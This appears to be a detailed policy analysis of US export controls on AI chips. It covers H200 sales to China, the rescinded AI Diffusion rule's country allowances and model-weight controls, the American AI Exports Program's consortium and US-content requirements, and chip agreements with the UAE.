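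The tariff applies to two narrow bands of chips. One covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200. The other covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second, which fits the MI325X. The H100 falls outside the first band because its memory is too slow, and the H20 falls outside it too. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt, but a seller who ships an H200 through the United States to an allied country still owes the tariff.

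### The dependence argument

The main argument for these sales is that they keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, its programming platform, and rely on libraries and debugging accumulated over years. Moving a large training system to Huawei's chips means rewriting and testing much of this code, and few Chinese companies have a reason to do that as long as they can buy Nvidia's chips. Each company that switches makes switching easier for the next, because it finds faults in Huawei's software and pays Huawei to fix them.

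Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. When BIS announced the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang made the commercial case for selling to China for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

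Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers have plenty of engineers, electricity and money, and that their main shortage is chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that Congress should reverse the policy. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, argued that private Chinese companies buy chips for work that ends up helping China's armed forces. Its top Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that Trump had made export controls something to trade in talks with Beijing.

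Much of this disagreement depends on whether Huawei can sell every chip it makes. If it can, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes no revenue from Huawei, because another Chinese company buys the Huawei chip that Alibaba would have bought, and China ends up with both. If Huawei has chips it can't sell, a buyer may choose an H200 instead of one of them, and Huawei then loses revenue and users. Huawei's output is limited by its supply of HBM and by Chinese factories' lack of the best machines, so the first case seems closer to the truth, at least for now.

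Even if sales do not reduce Huawei's revenue, they could keep Chinese developers on CUDA. But many of these developers already use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, rent abroad or obtained illegally, so they would keep writing for CUDA for some time without new sales. New sales would help only if they increased or prolonged CUDA use beyond that.

### How much compute the sales could have added

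The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, opposed the sales. In December 2025 it forecast that, without exports or smuggling, the AI chips added in the United States in 2026 would have 21 to 49 times the computing power of those added in China, depending on the number format used for the comparison. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that ratio to between about one and seven, depending on how many H200s Chinese companies wanted and whether Nvidia made more of them.

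Another critic, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that Huawei's chip output would have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If he is right, H200 exports equal to about 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output in computing power would match everything Huawei made that year.

Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Some of these orders may have exceeded real demand, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

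The licences Washington later granted support a lower estimate. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and the known allowances were up to 100,000 chips each. If all ten were allowed the maximum and bought it, China would have gained a million H200s. Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China had about a tenth of that, or 1.5 million. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would have increased China's compute by about two-thirds.

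All of these forecasts of what Chinese companies could gain depend on the assumption that Beijing would let them buy the chips.

### What China received in 2026

For most of the year, it did not. Chinese customs stopped clearing H200s in January, and officials called companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary, according to reports that Mayer Brown cites. Deliveries then lagged far behind American approvals:

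| Date in 2026 | American approvals | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| May | About ten Chinese companies cleared | None |
| July | Three more, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE | "Very few", according to Kessler |
| August | Allowances of up to 100,000 chips each | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Quarter to October 25 | Licences still in force | $2.4 billion of H200s and related products |
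| November 17 | Licences still in force | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping |

The May and July figures come from a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The August figures come from another Reuters report, in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relies on two people who spoke to the Financial Times.

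The August deliveries followed a change in Chinese policy. Beijing began to grant import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but it wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would not lose orders. Regulators said the companies could send chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. However, Hong Kong does not have the power supply to run that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

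Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China after the first H200 chips arrived there, Stan (2026) reported in August in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. It then shipped $2.4 billion of products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in a single quarter. Tao and Chi (2026) cite that figure from Nvidia's financial commentary in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*.

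At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy almost 90,000 H200s. The number could be lower, because Nvidia may have charged more and the $2.4 billion may include other equipment. Even 90,000 is less than a tenth of the million in the estimate above. That many chips would have added about 6% to China's compute at the end of 2025, and they would provide about a third of the capacity of the data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia. Sales of this size made little difference to Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion.

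They could still matter to the companies that received them. ByteDance and Tencent both develop large models, and 10,000 H200s in one place are enough for a serious training run. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Running at 30% of their peak, 10,000 H200s would take about two weeks to match the computation used in Beam's pretraining and more than five years to match the estimate for Grok 4.

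Nvidia stopped the shipments even though Washington had approved them, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt days after Huang resigned and two days after BIS released a rule on remote access to chips in other countries. Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls and national security the same day. Kress did not give a reason for the halt. The company may have been responding to political pressure in Washington, but it is unclear how much Beijing's restrictions contributed.

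### Which argument held up

Events so far have gone against the dependence argument. It relied on Chinese companies buying enough American chips to lose interest in moving their software to other chips, and Beijing did not let them. Washington offered the H20 again in July 2025 and the H200 in December, but China bought almost nothing for the following year. Huawei kept its protected market throughout. Before 2025, that protection could be attributed to American controls, but by 2026 it came from Chinese policy.

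Beijing's behaviour supports one premise of the case for selling, that Nvidia's chips threaten Chinese chipmakers. Officials would otherwise have had little reason to keep the chips out. A larger flow of H200s might well have taken orders from Huawei, but Beijing saw this too and could block the imports.

The critics were right that Chinese developers would use H200s to add compute when they could get them, but the large increases they forecast did not happen, so the record favours them only modestly. Because few chips were sold, the sales did little harm and did little to keep China dependent on American chips. They did allow Beijing to let in a batch when its companies were short of chips and block imports again when its chipmakers needed customers. An American policy that relies on Chinese purchases for its benefits is weak when Beijing can decide whether those purchases happen.

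Huang has kept arguing for selling chips to China. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he said China should have access to earlier generations of technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

### Bills to limit the president's discretion

In less than a year, the administration banned sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again and opened the way for sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast. Congress did not vote on any of these decisions, but three bills would give it a larger role in such decisions.

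The GAIN AI Act, which has not become law, would make chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The supply certification in the January rule has a similar purpose, but BIS can rewrite that rule without Congress, which it could not do with a law. The Senate put the bill into its version of the annual defence act in 2025, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

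Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the simpler SAFE CHIPS Act on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump's announcement on the H200. For 30 months, it would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy. This would have blocked the H200 and left the H20 on sale. Congress has not passed it, and it is not among the three export-control bills in the 2026 defence package.

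The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone furthest. Mast's original version, from December 2025, would make the government notify Congress 30 days before licensing AI chips for China and six other places, much as it does for arms sales. The version that Senator Jim Banks promoted in 2026 would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper and includes the B300. Other advanced chips, including the H200, would go through the 30-day review.

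The ban would constrain the president more than the review would. To block an arms sale, Congress has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If the same procedure applied to chips, opponents of an H200 licence would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach AI OVERWATCH to the defence package. The negotiated text released on December 8 included the bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Techkoll reported that, as of December 9, the package was before the House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers.

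## The AI Diffusion rule and its limits for each country

In January 2025, in its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It limited how many AI chips most countries could import and where large companies could train their most powerful models. Earlier controls had applied to China and a minority of other countries, but this rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with listed exemptions. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are models whose weights are unpublished (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

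Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Even so, no government has made a more direct attempt to decide where AI training takes place.

### Three groups of countries

The rule exempted 18 close allies from the limits: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 countries in Europe. A company based in one of them could import any number of chips for use in any of the 18, but it first had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models.

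For China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, along with Macau, BIS kept its presumption of denial.

All other countries fell into a middle group whose chip imports were capped. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. The group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, even though they are NATO members.

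As in the 2023 revision, the restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its chips were located, so a Polish company with a data centre in France could not use France's exemption.

### How many chips a country could buy

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule's text, each middle-group country had an allowance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores 15,832, so:

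790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The other limits convert in the same way:

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,699 |
| Country allowance, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Country allowance with full government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| Company approved for one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 269,900 |
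| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 |

Each country's allowance was a total for the three years. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the country's licensed imports reached the allowance, and would then refuse further applications. A government could have its country's allowance raised, up to double, by giving assurances to the US government.

Small orders needed no licence, only paperwork, and did not count towards the country allowance. The limit on these orders applied to a whole corporate group, so a company could not multiply it by creating subsidiaries. But 30 unrelated companies in one country could together have imported more through small orders in a single year than the country's entire allowance.

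The allowances for 120 countries added up to about six million H100s, roughly two-fifths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of these countries would never have come close to their limit, but the caps mattered to the few that wanted very large data centres.

### What one country could have trained

Suppose a middle-group country had put its whole allowance into one cluster of H100s and run them at 30% of their 16-bit peak:

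49,900 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that speed, the country would have taken about 11 weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights. In nine months, roughly the longest training run that makes sense, it could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 70% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s. The country's allowance came to more than six times that cluster's TPP.

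A country that bought the newer B300 would have done worse, because that chip's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The allowance would have covered about 14,100 B300s, whose combined 16-bit speed is more than a third lower than that of 49,900 H100s. They would have taken four months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The allowance would have lost value mainly because leading developers kept making their training runs larger. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a leading run two years after Grok 4 would use about 1.25 × 10²⁸ operations, and the country could have managed less than 3% of that in nine months. CSIS argues that the allowance would have shrunk as chips improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 13,000 GB300s and then to some 6,400 of the chips expected in 2027. That is misleading because, apart from the problem with 4-bit scores, fewer chips with the same total TPP can do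 about as much work.

According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, where a generation means about ten times as much training compute. In 2025, a country that used its whole chip allowance to train one model could have stayed less than a generation behind. By 2027, the same country would have been about a generation and a half behind. In practice the gap would have been wider, because cloud companies, universities and ministries would have divided the chips among themselves.

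The limits left plenty of room to train smaller national models. In one year, a single company using the small-order exception could have bought enough H100s to repeat Beam's pretraining in 12 weeks, or all of EngGPT2's training in about 31 hours.

### Where approved companies could put their chips

Large cloud companies needed far more chips than these allowances provided. BIS therefore let companies apply to become "validated end users", which could build data centres without a separate licence for each shipment.

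A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a single approval for every country outside the arms-embargoed group. In return, it had to limit where it put its compute:

- It could keep no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could keep no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.
- If it was American, it had to keep at least half in the United States.

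An American company with a million H100s would have needed to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in India. Because these limits were shares of the company's total, adding 7,000 chips in India after reaching the limit would have required it to own 100,000 more chips overall.

Other companies could apply for approval in one country at a time, within the rising limits in the table. Companies from the middle group also needed an agreement between their government and the US government.

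All approved companies had to meet security conditions, including windowless server rooms, background checks on staff and regular reports on where their chips were. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains.

Approved companies could not train a model above the weight-control threshold outside the United States and the 18 allies without permission, or rent out chips to train one for a customer based outside those countries. They could fine-tune such a model if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in its original training. They could also run models for users and rent out chips for that purpose. A middle-group country could therefore have hosted enormous data centres serving AI to its region while nearly all frontier training stayed in the United States and allied countries.

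This training ban did not cover chips bought under the country allowance, although BIS could have written similar conditions into individual licences. A national champion in Brazil could therefore have trained a model above the threshold on its own chips, but it would have faced the separate controls on model weights.

### The control on model weights

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model. A country with few chips could therefore benefit from a huge training run by obtaining the weights, so limits on chips alone would have left a way around the controls.

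Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the control on model weights initially applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That is about 28 times as many as Beam's pretraining used and a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Developers needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies were exempt if they stored the weights securely and outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for recipients based anywhere else.

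The control also covered weights produced abroad, through a new version of the foreign direct product rule. If the Brazilian company had trained its model on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a partner in Argentina.

The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, BIS would not have controlled a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, because anyone could already download something at least as good. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever any developer, including a Chinese one outside American control, published a stronger model.

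The exemption for published weights was probably unavoidable, since nobody can recall a file once it is on the internet. But it gave developers in the middle group a reason to publish. CSIS expected this to favour China, the largest source of open models, and thought the rule could promote an alternative to American technology.

### The case for the rule

Supporters had two main worries, one about electricity and one about smuggling.

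Demand for compute was growing too fast for American companies to build everything at home. They would build where power was cheap, permits were quick and governments offered incentives, and CSIS notes that these places might not be reliably aligned with Washington. A developer that moved its largest clusters abroad would put its chips and model weights within reach of another government. Each company had a commercial reason to move and little reason to worry about the combined effect. The rule's location shares addressed this directly by limiting how much of their compute these companies could place abroad.

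The second worry was that Chinese buyers could get chips through any large data centre in another country. BIS has too few officials to inspect them all, so the rule would have reduced the number of spare chips in circulation and sent large orders through companies that BIS had already checked. The caps would also have exposed some suspicious orders, such as one for 50,000 H100s from a small country with no AI industry. The small-order exception would have weakened this protection, because a smuggler could have collected chips from many small companies.

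Some middle-group countries would have benefited from the rule. Every advanced chip exported to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence, and the rule would have given these countries an allowance, an exception for small orders and a clearer route to approval.

### Objections from industry, allies and analysts

American technology companies warned that the rule would disrupt their business, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Oracle, which objected most publicly, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably take it over the 7% limit. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had much more compute in total, so 7% gave them more room in each country. The limit therefore favoured the largest companies over smaller rivals that had concentrated their investment in one country.

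The list of allies also caused resentment. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but were grouped with countries that had no such record. CSIS suggests that Washington also judged how well each country could enforce export rules. That test is reasonable, but countries that failed it had no published standard to work towards.

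In an article listed under The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion*, Fatih Oktay objected that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to countries' willingness to side with the United States against China. CSIS similarly argued that although few middle-group countries were likely to train a frontier model, Washington would now be telling them they were not allowed to try.

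Critics feared that middle-group countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers had little to offer in the short term, because Huawei was one or two generations behind Nvidia and could not make enough chips for China, let alone for export. The danger was greater over five or ten years. A government planning its data centres for the 2030s would have had good reason to avoid depending on a supplier whose home government could cut the country's chip allowance, and buying from Chinese chipmakers instead would have helped them grow. CSIS also considered a "Third Way", in which middle-group countries develop adequate technology of their own without joining either side.

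The requirement to remove Chinese equipment would have forced the choice earlier. Many data centres in the middle group used Chinese networking gear because it was cheap, and replacing it would have been expensive. Some owners would have paid, since approval would have let them buy hundreds of thousands of chips. Smaller owners might have decided that American approval was not worth the cost.

### Non-enforcement, a withdrawn draft and rescission

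The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Neither came for well over a year, and the text stayed in the regulations, which left companies unsure about the parts that repeated older guidance.

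A possible replacement leaked in March 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which relies on American press reports, describes a draft with three tiers based on the size of a purchase:

| Purchase | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300s | Simplified exemption, with conditions |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | American approval before applying for a licence |
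| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government and "matching investment" in American AI |

Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,500 H100s, twice the Diffusion rule's limit for small orders. The draft set no fixed cap for any country, so a buyer could have gone far beyond the Diffusion rule's allowances with US approval. But the draft also covered close allies, including Britain, which the Diffusion rule had exempted. The British company Nscale, which planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s, would have needed US approval under the draft.

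The top tier is hard to explain as a security measure, because investment in the United States does not stop chips in another country from reaching China. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the draft might help prevent diversion but worried that the government would use such broad licence requirements as leverage over allies. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position on exports. By March 13, the government had withdrawn the draft without explanation.

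The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion rule in November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The agency's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that BIS had never enforced the Diffusion rule. The rescission removed the country allowances and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept two less prominent parts: an exemption for companies that make or store chips on their way to permitted buyers, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

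### Which predictions can be checked

The limits never applied, so nobody can measure their effect by comparing capped countries with exempt ones. The rule may have had a small effect between January and May 2025, when companies had to plan without knowing whether it would survive. Some may have delayed projects in the middle group of countries, and others may have hurried to import chips before the deadline.

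CSIS predicted that Malaysia would lose the most from the rule. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it expected the country's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with ByteDance alone leasing 628 megawatts. By January 2026, the site at Nusajaya had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the national allowance. The rule would almost certainly have prevented any one company from owning a site of that size there, though several approved companies could have shared it. A company approved only for Malaysia could have had about 120,000 H100-equivalents at that point. A company with worldwide approval would have needed four million in total, about a quarter of the world's stock, to keep 280,000 in Malaysia.

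In November 2025, the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If these were B300s, the rule's basic allowances for the two countries would together have covered only about 28,000, although government assurances or company approvals could have made up the difference.

Since 2022, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide has gone to the United States without any rule requiring it, so the fear that training would leave the country looks overstated so far. American companies as a group would probably have met the 50% requirement easily, though a few might not have. However, the 72% figure is cumulative, so it would be slow to reflect a recent change.

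In November 2026, BIS described Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and began to require licences for exports to them. All five had been in the Diffusion rule's middle group. The Trump administration thus came to share some of the Biden administration's concern about chips reaching China through other countries, but it added restrictions for five countries instead of capping chip exports to about 120.

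The prediction that buyers would turn to China remains untested. Middle-group countries could keep buying Nvidia's chips, so their choices since 2025 are weak evidence of what they would have done under a cap. It is equally uncertain where Malaysia's chips would have gone, though American buyers would probably have taken many of them.

### From chips to named models

In a letter of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without any threshold for operations or chips. The requirement covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter treated access over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. The Diffusion rule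 had controlled only model weights, not such access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government to be concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, known software flaws. A second letter on June 26 let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

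## Requirements to use American hardware abroad

No US law requires anyone to train AI models on American chips, in the United States or abroad. The US government instead tries to make American hardware the easiest choice. It promotes packages of American technology to foreign buyers, attaches conditions to large chip exports, and warns companies against using Huawei's chips.

The policy began on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. The order is meant to extend the American lead in AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. The department took more than eight months to invite proposals. In the launch statement, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said he wanted the world's AI infrastructure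 to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

### What a package must contain

A single company rarely sells everything that a foreign ministry or bank needs to run AI, so companies apply in groups. The detailed terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). An American company must lead each consortium, and the package must cover five layers:

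1. Hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. Security for those models and systems
5. Applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

A package for hospitals might combine rented servers, software that cleans and labels patient records, a language model, protection against intruders and a program that drafts doctors' notes. The largest supplier in each layer, by value, must belong to the consortium. Applicants name a target market but do not need a buyer. A buyer can later take only some of the layers.

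For a consortium to offer a model, Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to it. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, an American company can meet the requirement by handling deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. A consortium could offer a French open-weight model if an American company provided those services. It could not offer one from DeepSeek or Alibaba, because the Commerce Department excludes open-weight models developed by companies from "countries of concern", which include China. It is less clear how officials would treat an American model that began as a fine-tuned version of a Chinese one.

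Companies based in a country of concern, or controlled by its government or citizens, cannot be consortium members, subcontractors or local partners. Applicants must disclose hardware from such companies, which suggests that a Chinese cable or optical component would not automatically disqualify a proposal.

### The 51% test and a server made in Taiwan

Under a separate test for the hardware layer, officials presume that a package has enough US content if that content makes up at least 51% of the layer's value. The International Trade Administration defines US content by manufacturing, counting American inputs, American assembly and American services associated with the manufacturing. This definition is a poor fit for an industry that designs its chips in California and makes them in Taiwan.

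Consider a server that sells for $400,000, with illustrative prices for its parts:

| Part of the server | Value | Place of manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI chips at $35,000 each | $280,000 | Taiwan, with Korean memory |
| Other imported parts | $50,000 | Asia |
| American-made parts | $30,000 | United States |
| Assembly and testing | $40,000 | United States |

On a strict reading, only the last two rows count:

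(30,000 + 40,000) ÷ 400,000 = 17.5%

The server falls far short even though an American company designed its most valuable parts and earns most of the money. Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%, so perhaps $210,000 of the $280,000 pays for design, software and profit. If officials counted that $210,000 as American, the American share would be (210,000 + 70,000) ÷ 400,000, or 70%. An applicant could argue that chip design is a service associated with manufacturing, but that argument is harder to make for Nvidia's profit.

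Making the chips entirely in the United States would also solve the problem, because the server would then reach 87.5%. TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but finished chips also need packaging and memory, most of which still come from Asia.

A consortium can also add other American content, because the test applies to the whole hardware layer, not each server. It would need about $273,000 of wholly American equipment or services for every server like this one. American cloud services might supply much of this, if officials accept them under a definition based on manufacturing.

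The call for proposals is slightly inconsistent about packages that fall below the 51% hardware threshold. One passage requires packages to meet it unless officials grant an exception in the national interest, but under another, missing it does not automatically disqualify a package. Either way, the commerce secretary makes the final decision after consulting other departments, and reaching 51% does not guarantee approval.

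The only exception with detailed terms allows a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" to be the main hardware supplier or provide the model, but only in a package for its own country. A Japanese server maker could lead the hardware layer of a package for Japan, but not for Vietnam. The exception does not help Nvidia much, because it is an American company with foreign suppliers. Packages built around Nvidia's chips depend on a generous definition of US content or on the secretary's discretion.

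### What designation offers, and who has it

American diplomats present a list of successful applicants to foreign governments and companies. Successful applicants can also get faster review of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders. One possible lender is the Export-Import Bank, which launched its ExportAI initiative in May 2026 to support exports that Commerce has designated, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Designation does not guarantee licences, loans or sales.

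Applicants had submitted 78 proposals when the window closed on June 30, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department designated the first 33 consortia on November 16, about two months later than its timetable implied for the last applicants. By then the administration had begun to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

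Salesforce is another leader. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes its package, which runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud system, and includes AI agents that use both Salesforce's own models and other companies' models. A customer could buy all this without importing a chip. Such sales spread American software and services but may not change where the world's AI chips are.

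A second phase opened on November 30 for what the US Department of Commerce calls on-demand consortia. Companies form these for a particular deal and have to supply only the layers it needs. This should suit large hardware orders better, since a government that wants 20,000 chips may not need an American labelling system.

The first designations are too recent to have produced much evidence of new sales. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had already raised the main doubt in June, arguing that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Microsoft and IBM sold technology around the world long before the program existed, so a contract signed by one of their consortia would not show that the program caused the sale. A customer that was about to choose a Chinese supplier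 and changed its mind would be better evidence. The Commerce Department did ask applicants to identify their foreign competitors, and it gives more weight to markets where American support could change the buyer's decision.

### Discouraging Huawei's chips

The US government also tries to make rival Chinese chips legally risky to use. On May 13, 2025, BIS published guidance on advanced Chinese AI chips that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

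BIS presumes that the Ascend chips fall under the foreign direct product rule and that whoever made or supplied them lacked the necessary licence. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, service or resell an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. By publishing its presumption, BIS made it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. A Malaysian company that installed Ascend servers could therefore face fines or lose access to American suppliers, even if no American had any part in the sale.

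BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risks, but kept the same legal theory. China's government called the guidance bullying and threatened legal action against companies that helped enforce it.

The guidance does not require anyone to buy American chips. A company can comply by using chips from another country or by not building a data centre. In practice Nvidia and AMD gain most, because few other companies sell comparable chips.

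An episode in Malaysia suggests the pressure has some effect. A week after the guidance, a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without explanation. The episode is weak evidence, since Huawei had few chips to spare for export and the project might have stalled anyway.

### The United Arab Emirates

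The largest agreements are with Gulf monarchies, which have money and energy and want to become centres of AI. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the ruling family, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

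In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The United States used this promise as leverage. Press reports in October 2025 linked the first licences under the agreement to Emirati investment commitments, and those licences covered chips for American companies, not G42. G42 received approval only in November 2025, when it and the Saudi company Humain were cleared for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, which some press reports took to mean 35,000 each.

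G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in late 2023 that the company was already phasing out Chinese equipment because it could not keep working with both the United States and China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 a few months later, under security assurances that the US and UAE governments had discussed.

In July 2026, BIS replaced much of the case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients. The terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

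| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence needed, with favourable review |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies not on the list | Licence needed |

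The exemption applies only if BIS has approved both the final recipient and every end user. It sets no cap on the number of chips and no limit on the size of the models that approved companies can train.

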